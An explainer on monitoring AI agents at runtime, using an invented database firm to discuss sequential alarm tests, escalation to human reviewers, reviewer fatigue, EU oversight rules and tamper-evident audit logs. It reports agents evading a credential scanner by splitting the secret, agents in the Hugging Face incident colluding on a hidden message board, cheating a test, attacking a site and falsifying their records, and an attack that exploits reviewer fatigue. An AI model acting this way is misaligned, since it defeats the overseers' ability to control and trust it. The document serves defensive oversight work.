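At 30% the hypothesis is false, but the evidence still tends to shrink, because the good windows reduce it more than the bad ones increase it. The evidence tends to grow only when the share exceeds about 35%. The firm could lower this threshold to 31% by multiplying by 0.83 for a good window instead of 0.8. The expected factor would then be 1, the most that Ville's inequality allows.

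The 5% also applies to each job separately. With 100 jobs a day, the firm could average up to five false alarms daily. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* suggests dividing the permitted probability among the runs when a guarantee has to cover all of them. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, the firm would allow each job 0.05%. The alarm level would rise from 20 to 2,000, and the monitor would need 19 bad windows in a row instead of eight.

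### The cumulative-sum test

A good start to a job makes this test slow. After 20 good windows, the evidence has fallen to about 0.01, and the monitor again needs 19 bad windows in a row to reach 20. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never carrying a value below 1 into the next reading. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give its formula as

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1),

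where *M*ₙ is the evidence after reading *n*, and *L*ₙ is the factor for that reading. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which explains the name. With the firm's factors, eight bad windows in a row set off the alarm however many good windows came before.

In the classical version, *L*ₙ is the probability of the reading after a change divided by its probability before. If bad windows rose from a quarter to half of all windows, *L*ₙ would be 2 for a bad window and 2/3 for a good one. When both probabilities are known exactly, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case. But the firm would have to guess what readings a faulty job produces.

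Restarting the evidence also weakens the guarantee. With an alarm level of 20, Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Shin and colleagues prove only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 readings. At 10,000 windows a day, this guarantee would permit 500 false alarms daily. To guarantee an average of no more than one a day, the firm would need an alarm level of 10,000, which 23 bad windows in a row would reach.

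This may be stricter than necessary, because the true time between false alarms can be much longer than the guaranteed minimum. Shin and colleagues recommend a related test, Shiryaev–Roberts, when nobody can calculate a tighter level. It replaces max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1) with *M*ₙ₋₁ + 1 and never raises the alarm later than CUSUM at the same level. After a long run of good windows, it would need 18 bad ones to reach 10,000. Their method can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the delay then grows with the time the stream has been running.

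### Tests on language models

Sadhuka and colleagues apply an evidence process to agents that solve problems in several steps. A separate model, the verifier, scores the work after each step. The evidence is the probability of the scores so far among runs that fail, divided by their probability among runs that succeed. These probabilities are unknown, so the researchers train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the ratio.

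An estimated ratio can exceed 20 more often than Ville's inequality allows, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the alarm level from data. They record the highest evidence in each successful calibration run and choose a level that few of these runs exceed. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm, they need at least 59 successful runs. The invented firm could easily collect that many, because nearly all of its jobs end well.

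Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simpler rule. The monitor checks the verifier's score after each step and raises an alarm the first time it falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold with conformal risk control, counting a whole safe run as one false alarm if its score ever drops below the threshold. If the firm had 199 sound test jobs and a 5% limit on false alarms, it could use the highest threshold at which no more than nine of those jobs set off an alarm, since (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 5%. Because the calibration uses whole runs, the monitor needs no further correction for checking the score repeatedly. Readings within a job may also depend on each other, as long as the test jobs resemble the jobs in use.

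Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, where a verifier scored each step of a language model's solution. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps. E-valuator caught more of them, but much later. The version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality without recalibration also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% for one of the two models.

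By contrast, Sadhuka and colleagues reported that E-valuator stopped failed runs earlier than a calibrated threshold did. Part of the disagreement may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late failures looks slower. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless responses, the single threshold caught the most failures and still raised its alarms earlier.

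The choice of signal made a larger difference. On FineHarm, the monitor caught nearly all harmful responses when it used a verifier trained for that task. It caught fewer than 80% of harmful responses on another set of conversations, where it used a general safety classifier. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the language model's own probabilities for its words, which take almost no computation. The monitor then caught about 50% of wrong answers, down from over 90%, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

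#### Controlling failures that set off no alarm

Schirmer and colleagues can also set the threshold to limit the share of failed runs that raise no alarm. To do this, they calibrate on failed runs and accept however many false alarms result. They write that E-valuator can't limit this share, although Sadhuka and colleagues say it could if the two hypotheses were swapped.

Both methods lack data when harm is rare. The invented firm has only 27 losses in its 20,000 original test windows. Even if all 27 had set off an alarm, the firm could claim with 95% confidence only that at most about 10.5% of losses would go undetected.

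The definition of a false alarm also differs. Both groups label a run by how it ended. This makes sense for a wrong answer, which is wrong whether or not anyone catches it. But for database windows with an *r* of 3%, labels based on outcomes would count 97% of alarms as false. Limiting false alarms by this definition would bias the monitor against flagging windows at three times the firm's risk limit.

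### When the barrier function itself is wrong

The tests so far have taken the barrier estimates as given. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, from October 2026, tests whether a barrier function is still reliable. In this kind of barrier certificate, the function's starting value limits the probability of leaving the safe set, so a higher value means more danger. The limit holds only if the function does not rise on average while the system runs. A neural network trained on examples may not meet this condition, or may stop meeting it when the surroundings change.

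This condition is the hypothesis under test. Each step multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (change in the function's value),

where the monitor chooses λ before it sees the change. It sets λ higher when the function has recently been rising and to zero when it has been falling. A quiet period therefore costs little evidence, which addresses the problem that CUSUM solves by restarting.

The researchers ran simulations from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each, and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. With a constant alarm level of 20, the results were:

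| Simulated system | Barrier function | Starting states with alarms in over 5% of runs | Alarm rate from the worst starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional system | Valid | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, disturbed after step 100 | Invalid | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Second oscillator, with a learned controller | Invalid | 79.0% | 96.3% |

False alarms stayed well within the bound. The table may make detection look more complete than it was, because a starting state counts as detected once more than 5% of its runs set off an alarm. At the paper's default setting, which requires more evidence early in a run, the monitor raised an alarm in just under half of all runs with an invalid function.

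#### What the protective stop changed

The researchers tested an alarm on a robot arm. They ran three tasks from ten starting positions each, once without a fault and once with each of six faults, such as rotated movement commands or a constant force pushing the hand. This gave 30 fault-free runs and 180 faulty ones. The protective stop reduced the number of faulty runs that left the safe set from 83 to 19.

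These figures come from an alarm level that starts low and rises during the run, which detects problems earlier but weakens the false-alarm guarantee. For this setting, the paper's formula bounds the false-alarm rate at 27% per run instead of the nominal 10%. The 30 fault-free runs without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

| Alarm level | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the safe set despite the stop |
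|---|---|---|---|
| Lower at the start | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The first two settings detected almost the same number of faulty runs, but the constant level let twice as many leave the safe set because its alarms came later. In some runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds at 20 steps a second, before enough evidence had built up. At the most sensitive setting, when an alarm came before the arm left, the median lead was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. That is enough time for an automatic stop but not for a person to assess the case.

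The stop prevented exits but did not help the robot finish its task. The robot completed the task in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

#### Two different alarms

A monitor should have separate alarms for a low barrier value and for a barrier function that can no longer be trusted. In the disturbed oscillator, 47% of runs set off an alarm at the default setting, yet none left the safe set. The alarms were correct because the function no longer met its conditions, but the system was not about to cause harm. Similarly, when a weak force pushed the robot arm, half of the 30 runs set off an alarm, although none left the safe set even without the stop. A system may also approach danger in a way that is fully consistent with its barrier function.

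For the invented firm, an estimate below the critical value means the administrator should look at the queued commands. A warning from the evidence test on bad windows means instead that the job does not resemble the tests used to build the calibration table. The job may be dangerous, or it may be harmless work of a new kind. Either way, the firm should not take a good estimate as reassurance until someone has used windows with known outcomes to check whether the table still applies.

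### Dependent readings and slow harms

The readings in an evidence process do not have to be independent, but the hypothesis must hold for each reading given all the earlier ones. Suppose a quarter of the firm's jobs are large cleanups in which every window is bad, and the other jobs have no bad windows. A quarter of all windows are then bad, as the hypothesis allows. But every cleanup sets off the alarm at its eighth window, so 25% of jobs raise an alarm instead of 5%. The firm could use a separate hypothesis for cleanups or calibrate on whole jobs, as Schirmer and colleagues do.

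Whole-job calibration has its own difficulty because one job can affect the next. An agent may keep notes between jobs, or a mistake in one job may leave the database in a state that makes later mistakes more likely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating safety bounds from such dependent records as an open problem for language model agents.

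All of these tests can miss slow harms. If an update raises the share of bad windows from 25% to 30% in every job, the firm's evidence will usually shrink during each job and then reset to 1 for the next. Running CUSUM across jobs with smaller factors could detect the change, but only after many windows. A command that schedules a purge for midnight is even harder to catch, because it takes up only one window and so produces no run of bad readings. The monitor has to recognise that command from its content before the agent issues it.

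## Handing the case to a human

When a monitor catches a dangerous command, a person who has usually been doing something else has to work out what the agent was about to do and decide whether to allow it. The agent has to do something safe until the person decides.

### What the reviewer needs to see

An escalation at the invented firm might contain the following:

| Part of the message | Invented case |
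|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 2% chance of an irrecoverable loss in this window (95% interval for similar windows: 1.2% to 3.1%) |
| Proxies behind the estimate | 41,200 records affected; newest tested backup is nine days old |
| Proposed action | Delete all customers with no order since 2019, with the exact command |
| Time left | The agent is paused, but its unfinished work locks a table that the invoicing run needs at 18:00 |
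| Options | Approve, make a backup and then approve, change the command, or reject it |

The message gives the risk as a percentage because few people can interpret a *B* of −0.30 at a glance. Seeing the proxies lets the administrator correct the monitor, for example by pointing out a second copy of the data that the monitor can't detect.

The message includes the exact command because the agent's own summary may leave out the dangerous part. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A preview of what the command would do is even better. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that runs AI agents for chain businesses, whose tools can produce such a preview without carrying out the command.

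If the interval is wide, the administrator may need to check the backup before deciding anything else. In AgentRunner, a second language model reviews risky plans. If its reported confidence in an objection is below 0.6, the objection becomes a warning and does not block the plan. This reduces false alarms, but a barrier monitor should become more cautious as its uncertainty grows.

### Who should receive it

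*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, they may be responsible for harm they can't prevent. A junior employee at the invented firm would be in this position if they saw the alert but had to phone a manager to stop the agent.

The person who gave the agent its task knows what the task was for but may be eager to see it finished. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert this person, who may resume the work after a false alarm. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system that pages the safety, security and research teams about its most serious alerts.

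At the invented firm, the administrator on duty can handle a low barrier estimate without help, but a warning that a job no longer resembles the calibration tests should also go to whoever maintains the calibration table. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish overseeing single outputs in real time from overseeing the system's behavior across many tasks.

A warning can reach people without reaching those who need to act on it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation, and that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. An internal team had seen early signs in May, but OpenAI says their significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible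 for the response.

### What the agent does while it waits

The default action can be a pause, continued work with fewer permissions, or a fallback that returns the system to a safe state. Each can fail:

| Default action | Suitable when | How it could fail at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Nothing gets worse while the agent is idle | The agent stops halfway through moving a table, and other programs read the incomplete copy |
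| Fewer permissions | Useful work remains that cannot cause the harm | The agent may no longer delete records, but writes a script that another program runs later |
| Safe fallback | Someone has prepared and tested it | Restoring an old version of a table erases orders that customers placed during the job |

Pausing is dangerous when the process continues without the agent or when the agent was keeping things safe. If the example agent has already scheduled a purge for midnight, pausing the agent does not stop the purge. A self-driving car on a motorway has to keep steering as it slows down and waits for the driver to take over.

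Letting the agent continue with fewer permissions avoids some of the delay. Trębacz and colleagues report that when their automatic reviewer denied an action, the agent found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. But an agent may look for a way around the restriction. OpenAI describes a case in which a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access credential. The model then split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The firm therefore has to enforce a restriction through the database's own permissions, not through instructions to the agent or a search for forbidden words.

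For the invented firm, the best default is to pause the agent between transactions. A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all. If the alarm comes during one, the database can undo the unfinished part, which is a small, well-tested fallback. The monitor also has to suspend any jobs the agent has scheduled.

The pause must last until someone answers, even if the computer restarts. When a case needs human approval, AgentRunner saves it to permanent storage as "pending approval". After a restart, the software rebuilds the task from this record alone. It also gives each operation a key so that it can recognise a repeated command and avoid running it twice. Pan and Hou say that the pending state survives restarts, but they report no test of this.

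A saved command can become dangerous while it waits for approval. "Delete all customers with no order this year" might match 300 records when the agent proposes it and 40,000 when the administrator approves it after New Year. The monitor should recompute the estimate just before the command runs and request a new decision if the estimated risk has risen.

### How long people take to respond

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. They define takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In an earlier analysis they cite, the studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

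The mean response time is a poor basis for a time limit because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Response times also depend on the situation. In one of the experiments, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds, so dense traffic delayed them more than the phone call did.

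Giving people more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe evidence that drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer, but say this approach needs more research.

These times measure how soon drivers begin to act and don't reflect how well they choose. A database administrator also has to open and read the message. If the invented agent works around the clock on one job at a time, it completes nearly six steps a second. At that rate, the firm's delay allowance of ten steps lasts less than two seconds, which is too short even for the average driver to respond. The agent has to pause automatically, because no realistic critical value could allow for a half-hour response.

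Even automatic handovers can start too late. In *Diffusion-SAFE*, Fan and Kennedy (2025) studied a handover in the opposite direction, from a human driver to software. The software predicts 15 possible paths over the next three seconds and begins to take over when more than half of them would leave the safe area. The handover failed in 7% of cases in simulation and 13% of cases with a small real car.

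Fan and Kennedy call late triggering the dominant cause of failure in simulation. On sharp turns, the software sometimes reacted too late for the car to recover. They do not say how many failures this caused. For the real car, they say only that noise and delays in the sensors and controls made late triggering worse. Their failure rates cover only the cases in which the software began to take over, omitting any danger that set off no alarm.

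Their comparison of handover methods shows a separate problem with shared control. Averaging the human's and the software's commands during the handover succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 93% for their method and 89% for an immediate switch. If one controller swerves left to avoid an obstacle and the other swerves right, the averaged command leads straight into it. Similarly, the administrator and the database agent should not repair the same table at the same time, because repairs that are sensible separately can cause damage when combined.

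### How many cases a person can review

If a careful review took half an hour instead of ten minutes, the 109 daily escalations would take about 55 hours. That would occupy about seven full-time reviewers each day, and the firm would need nine or ten on its payroll to cover weekends. A single reviewer handling every case would have about four minutes for each.

Turan simulated what happens when reviewers tire. A guard, using fixed rules and a language model, gave each of the 125 difficult agent actions a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity. After that, each additional case lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should escalate:

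| Reviewer's capacity, in cases | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, safety is highest when only some cases are escalated, because harmless cases use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. A tired reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is better than letting them all through. If the reviewer could see all the cases at once and start with the highest scores, adding low-scoring cases at the end would do no harm in this model. But the invented firm's cases arrive throughout the day, so it could sort only those waiting.

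The simulation contains no data from real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the peak follows directly from it. The curve does not account for rest, and it assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. A language model played the three reviewer personas, whose agreement on which actions were risky was 0.52.

The best shares to escalate would not apply to the invented firm either. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, about two-thirds, so it is unsurprising that escalating about that share worked best. At the invented firm, only one window in 1,000 is past the limit.

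An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, but when it escalated only 26%, the attack did not succeed until about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both policies failed equally often.

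### Escalating more or less

One reason to escalate more often is that automatic judgement is unreliable on difficult actions. In Turan's tests, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan set the penalty for missing the worst kind of action at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm, and at that ratio, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. A person may also know things that are missing from the data, such as a customer's request to keep an old account.

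Trębacz and colleagues argue for escalating less, based on their experience with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users who have to approve too many actions may switch off the restrictions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might do. Other users approve commands they don't understand.

A second AI agent can review the actions that would otherwise go to the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the coding agent may act freely. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have had to review all 720 actions.

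This is a large saving, but the automatic reviewer also makes mistakes. In artificial test cases, it denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far, for example by transferring data without permission. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from three kinds of malicious instructions hidden in text. That figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering, the harms the invented firm worries about. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious. They also warn that the reviewer can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox and may approve a request from a model that hides its intentions.

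Suppose the invented firm added such a reviewer, which cleared 90% of its false alarms but also 10% of its real ones. The administrator would receive about 18 cases a day, or nine hours of careful work. The results below assume Turan's fatigue curve with a capacity of 25 and dangerous cases spread evenly through the day:

| Arrangement | Cases a day | Dangerous windows among them | Dangerous windows stopped |
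|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for everything | 109 | 9 | about 5 |
| Seven reviewers | 109 | 9 | 9 |
| Automatic reviewer, then one person | about 18 | about 8 | about 8 |

Seven reviewers stop the most dangerous windows, but a firm that can afford only one reviewer would do better with the automatic reviewer. This conclusion depends on an assumed curve and assumed error rates, so the firm would need to measure both. It could also exempt its most valuable tables from automatic clearance, since one mistake there might cost more than a year of reviews.

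### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. It did not monitor every training or evaluation run in which a model could use tools. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as its model Sol. For Astra, a newer model with potentially critical hacking abilities, the requirement covers all use with tools.

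Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automatic investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or destructive behaviour. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Pausing is the right default when the teams are uncertain. OpenAI does not say how many alerts reach people or how many are false.

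Up to an hour may therefore pass between the first detection and the pause. If an intrusion would otherwise continue for days, pausing it within an hour could prevent most of the harm, and an hour is far shorter than the week it took OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face breach. But an hour is much too long to stop a single destructive command. The invented agent would complete about 417 windows in that time, and if each had an *r* of 2%, at least one irrecoverable loss would be almost certain. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, also warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

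### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight, as amended up to July 2026. The rule applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

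- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Under the last requirement, an abrupt stop isn't enough if it leaves the system in a dangerous condition. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration or border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

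According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An agent that merges customer records would probably not count as high-risk, but the same firm might use another agent that does. Article 14 sets no maximum response time or number of cases per reviewer, so a provider could install a stop button and still leave its overseers too little time to use it.

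### Testing the handover

The invented firm can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers. It takes dangerous windows from its test copy, presents them as ordinary escalations, and ensures that approving them doesn't affect the live database. If reviewers stop 18 of 20 planted cases, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 99%. The reviewers would have to stop all of 59 planted cases for the firm to claim with 95% confidence that they stop at least 95% of such cases.

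The firm should plant cases both early and late in a shift to get the measurements of fatigue that Turan's simulation lacks. Planted cases should also be rare enough that they don't make reviewers more alert than usual.

Severity ratings in such tests need care. OpenAI tested its July monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it took effect. OpenAI may have rated it low because so little was running there, but if the reason was the timeout, it rated the outcome instead of the risk.

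The default action needs its own test. The firm can send an escalation at three in the morning, leave it unanswered, and restart the server. The agent should still be paused when the administrator arrives, and if the administrator approves the command, it should run only once.

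## Keeping the audit trail

Months after an escalation, an auditor or a customer's lawyer may ask whether the monitor and the administrator acted correctly. The firm's records should let that person repeat the monitor's calculation and see what the administrator knew.

### What goes into a record

This is a complete record of the invented firm's earlier escalation, in which the agent wanted to delete all customers with no order since 2019:

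| Written | Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:27 | Window | Number 6,021 of the day |
| | Agent | Versions of the language model, its instructions and its memory |
| | Proxies | 41,200 records affected; newest tested backup nine days old |
| | Estimator | Version 3, with the three-band calibration table |
| | Estimate | *r* = 2%, *B* = −0.30 (95% interval −0.49 to −0.09) |
| | Critical value in force | 0.52 |
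| | Decision | Escalate; agent paused before the deletion |
| | Message | Exact text and command that the administrator saw |
| 3 March, 14:41 | Response | Administrator's name; opened the message at 14:33; chose "make a backup and then approve" |
| 3 March, 15:21 | Second check | New backup passed a restore test; *r* = 0.02%, *B* = 1.70; command ran once |
| 3 September | Outcome | No irrecoverable loss found |

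An outsider can run version 3 of the estimator on the two proxies. The window falls in the high score band of the calibration table, which gives the recorded *r* and *B*. *B* is below 0.52, so the monitor followed its rule. If the firm had recorded only "high risk, escalated", nobody could check that. The firm also has to keep old versions of the estimator, because a newer one might give a different result.

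The outcome is recorded six months later because people can be slow to notice missing data. It is weak evidence about the original 2% risk estimate, because the new backup removed most of the risk before the command ran.

Ordinary software logs often leave out the administrator's role. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about firms that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants evidence of who the reviewer was, what they could decide, what triggered the intervention, and what happened next.

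The firm should keep the same record, except for the administrator's part, for windows that the monitor did not escalate. Otherwise it can't look for misses later.

Each change to the critical value needs its own entry. If someone lowers the value from 0.52 to 0.40, the entry should give both values, the time of the change, who approved it, and the calculation behind it.

The record should also show when the monitor was down, because windows that the agent completes during that time get no estimate. A crashed monitor can't log its own downtime, so a separate program has to record when the monitor stopped, when it restarted and how many windows the agent completed in between.

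### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone might alter the record afterwards to blame or protect the administrator. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and nobody can in practice change the data without changing the code.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses such a chain for its audit log. Applied to the invented record, it works like this:

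1. **Compute a hash for the entry.** The program combines the previous entry's hash, the new entry's number and its content, and computes a hash from all three. Suppose the result begins with a93f.
2. **Store that hash in the next entry.** The next entry's own hash therefore depends on a93f, and so does the hash of every entry after it.
3. **Recompute the chain to check it.** Suppose someone has changed 41,200 records to 412. The entry's content no longer gives a93f. If the culprit has replaced that hash too, it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every later hash as well.
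4. **Give someone else the latest hash.** A person with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain. If an outside auditor receives a copy of the latest hash every hour, the altered chain will not match the auditor's copy.

Without the last step, the outsider still has to trust the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log an operator keeps within its own systems. The paper stores the outside copy on a blockchain but notes that a timestamping service or a public log could do a similar job. For the invented firm, an auditor's mailbox might be enough.

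With hourly copies, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next hash is sent. The chain shows only that the log has changed and can't restore an altered entry, so the firm also needs a separate backup.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain does not prove that an entry was true when the monitor wrote it. If the backup software wrongly reported a successful restore test, the chain preserves the error.

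The chain can't show that the log is complete either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives every event.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no check of a log can detect a rule violation the log omits, because the remaining entries and their hashes are the same as they would be if the violation had never happened. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

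The invented firm already has an outside log, because its database records every command that changes data. Each day, a program can match those commands to the monitor's entries and report any command from a window with no entry. This works only if the agent can't edit the database's log. Someone other than the administrator should also receive the report, since the administrator may have access to both logs.

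### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from incomplete records. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done, and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

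They had two main sources. One was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that:

- roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July;
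- about 700 of them took part in the attack, which grew out of a joint effort to cheat on a test;
- the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked, not in stealing the answers;
- agents joined even though their own reasoning recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The last two findings depended on having records of the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A list of commands would have shown that the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less about why.

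The records also had serious gaps. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. It checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

To measure completeness, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched its transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts would have been less suitable because OpenAI had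 selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, agents had also gained enough control over the system that held the message board to make editing or deleting messages relatively feasible, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the 20th. METR thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. If someone outside that system had held a hash of the board from 13 July, investigators could have checked whether messages posted by then had changed.

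### Misses among the silent windows

Even an accurate and complete log doesn't show which of the windows the monitor didn't escalate were dangerous. Each day, the hypothetical monitor escalates 109 windows and stays silent in 9,891, one of which is past the limit. The administrator sees only the escalations, which are 9 real cases and 100 false alarms, and would see the same ones if the monitor missed 40 dangerous windows a day instead of one.

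The remedy is to review some silent windows at random. If a share *p* of them is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of silent windows were bad, the chance of finding none in 300 reviews would be just under 5%. So if the reviewers find no bad windows in 300, the firm can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of silent windows are bad. If they find none in 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%. When reviewers find no bad windows, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of reviews.

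These bounds are weak for a firm with so many windows. One percent of 9,891 is 99 misses a day, and 0.1% is still 10. At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 500 hours. Simple sampling is also a poor way to find the one window the monitor misses each day. A reviewer who checked ten random silent windows a day would find a miss about once every 2.7 years.

A reviewer can't observe *r* in a silent window either, but they can check whether the commands could have destroyed data that no backup held. If doubt remains, they can rerun the window on a copy of the database as it was before the window. No loss in 300 reruns would bound that window's *r* at 1%, the firm's limit. The firm could do this for only a small number of windows, because each needs its own copy.

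#### Sampling more where misses are likely

The firm can find more misses by reviewing more windows whose estimates are close to the critical value. Suppose 400 silent windows a day have an estimated *B* between 0.52 and 0.82, and the daily miss is among them. The firm reviews 50 windows a day:

| Estimated *B* | Silent windows a day | Reviewed a day | Each reviewed window represents |
|---|---|---|---|
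| 0.52 to 0.82 | 400 | 40 | 10 windows |
| Above 0.82 | 9,491 | 10 | about 949 windows |

Over 30 days, the reviewers would find three bad windows on average, all in the first group. Each stands for 10 bad windows, so the firm would estimate 30 misses in 30 days, or one a day. Because the estimate rests on three finds, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.9 misses a day. If the firm had spread the same 1,500 reviews evenly over all silent windows, it would have had about a one in seven chance of finding any miss.

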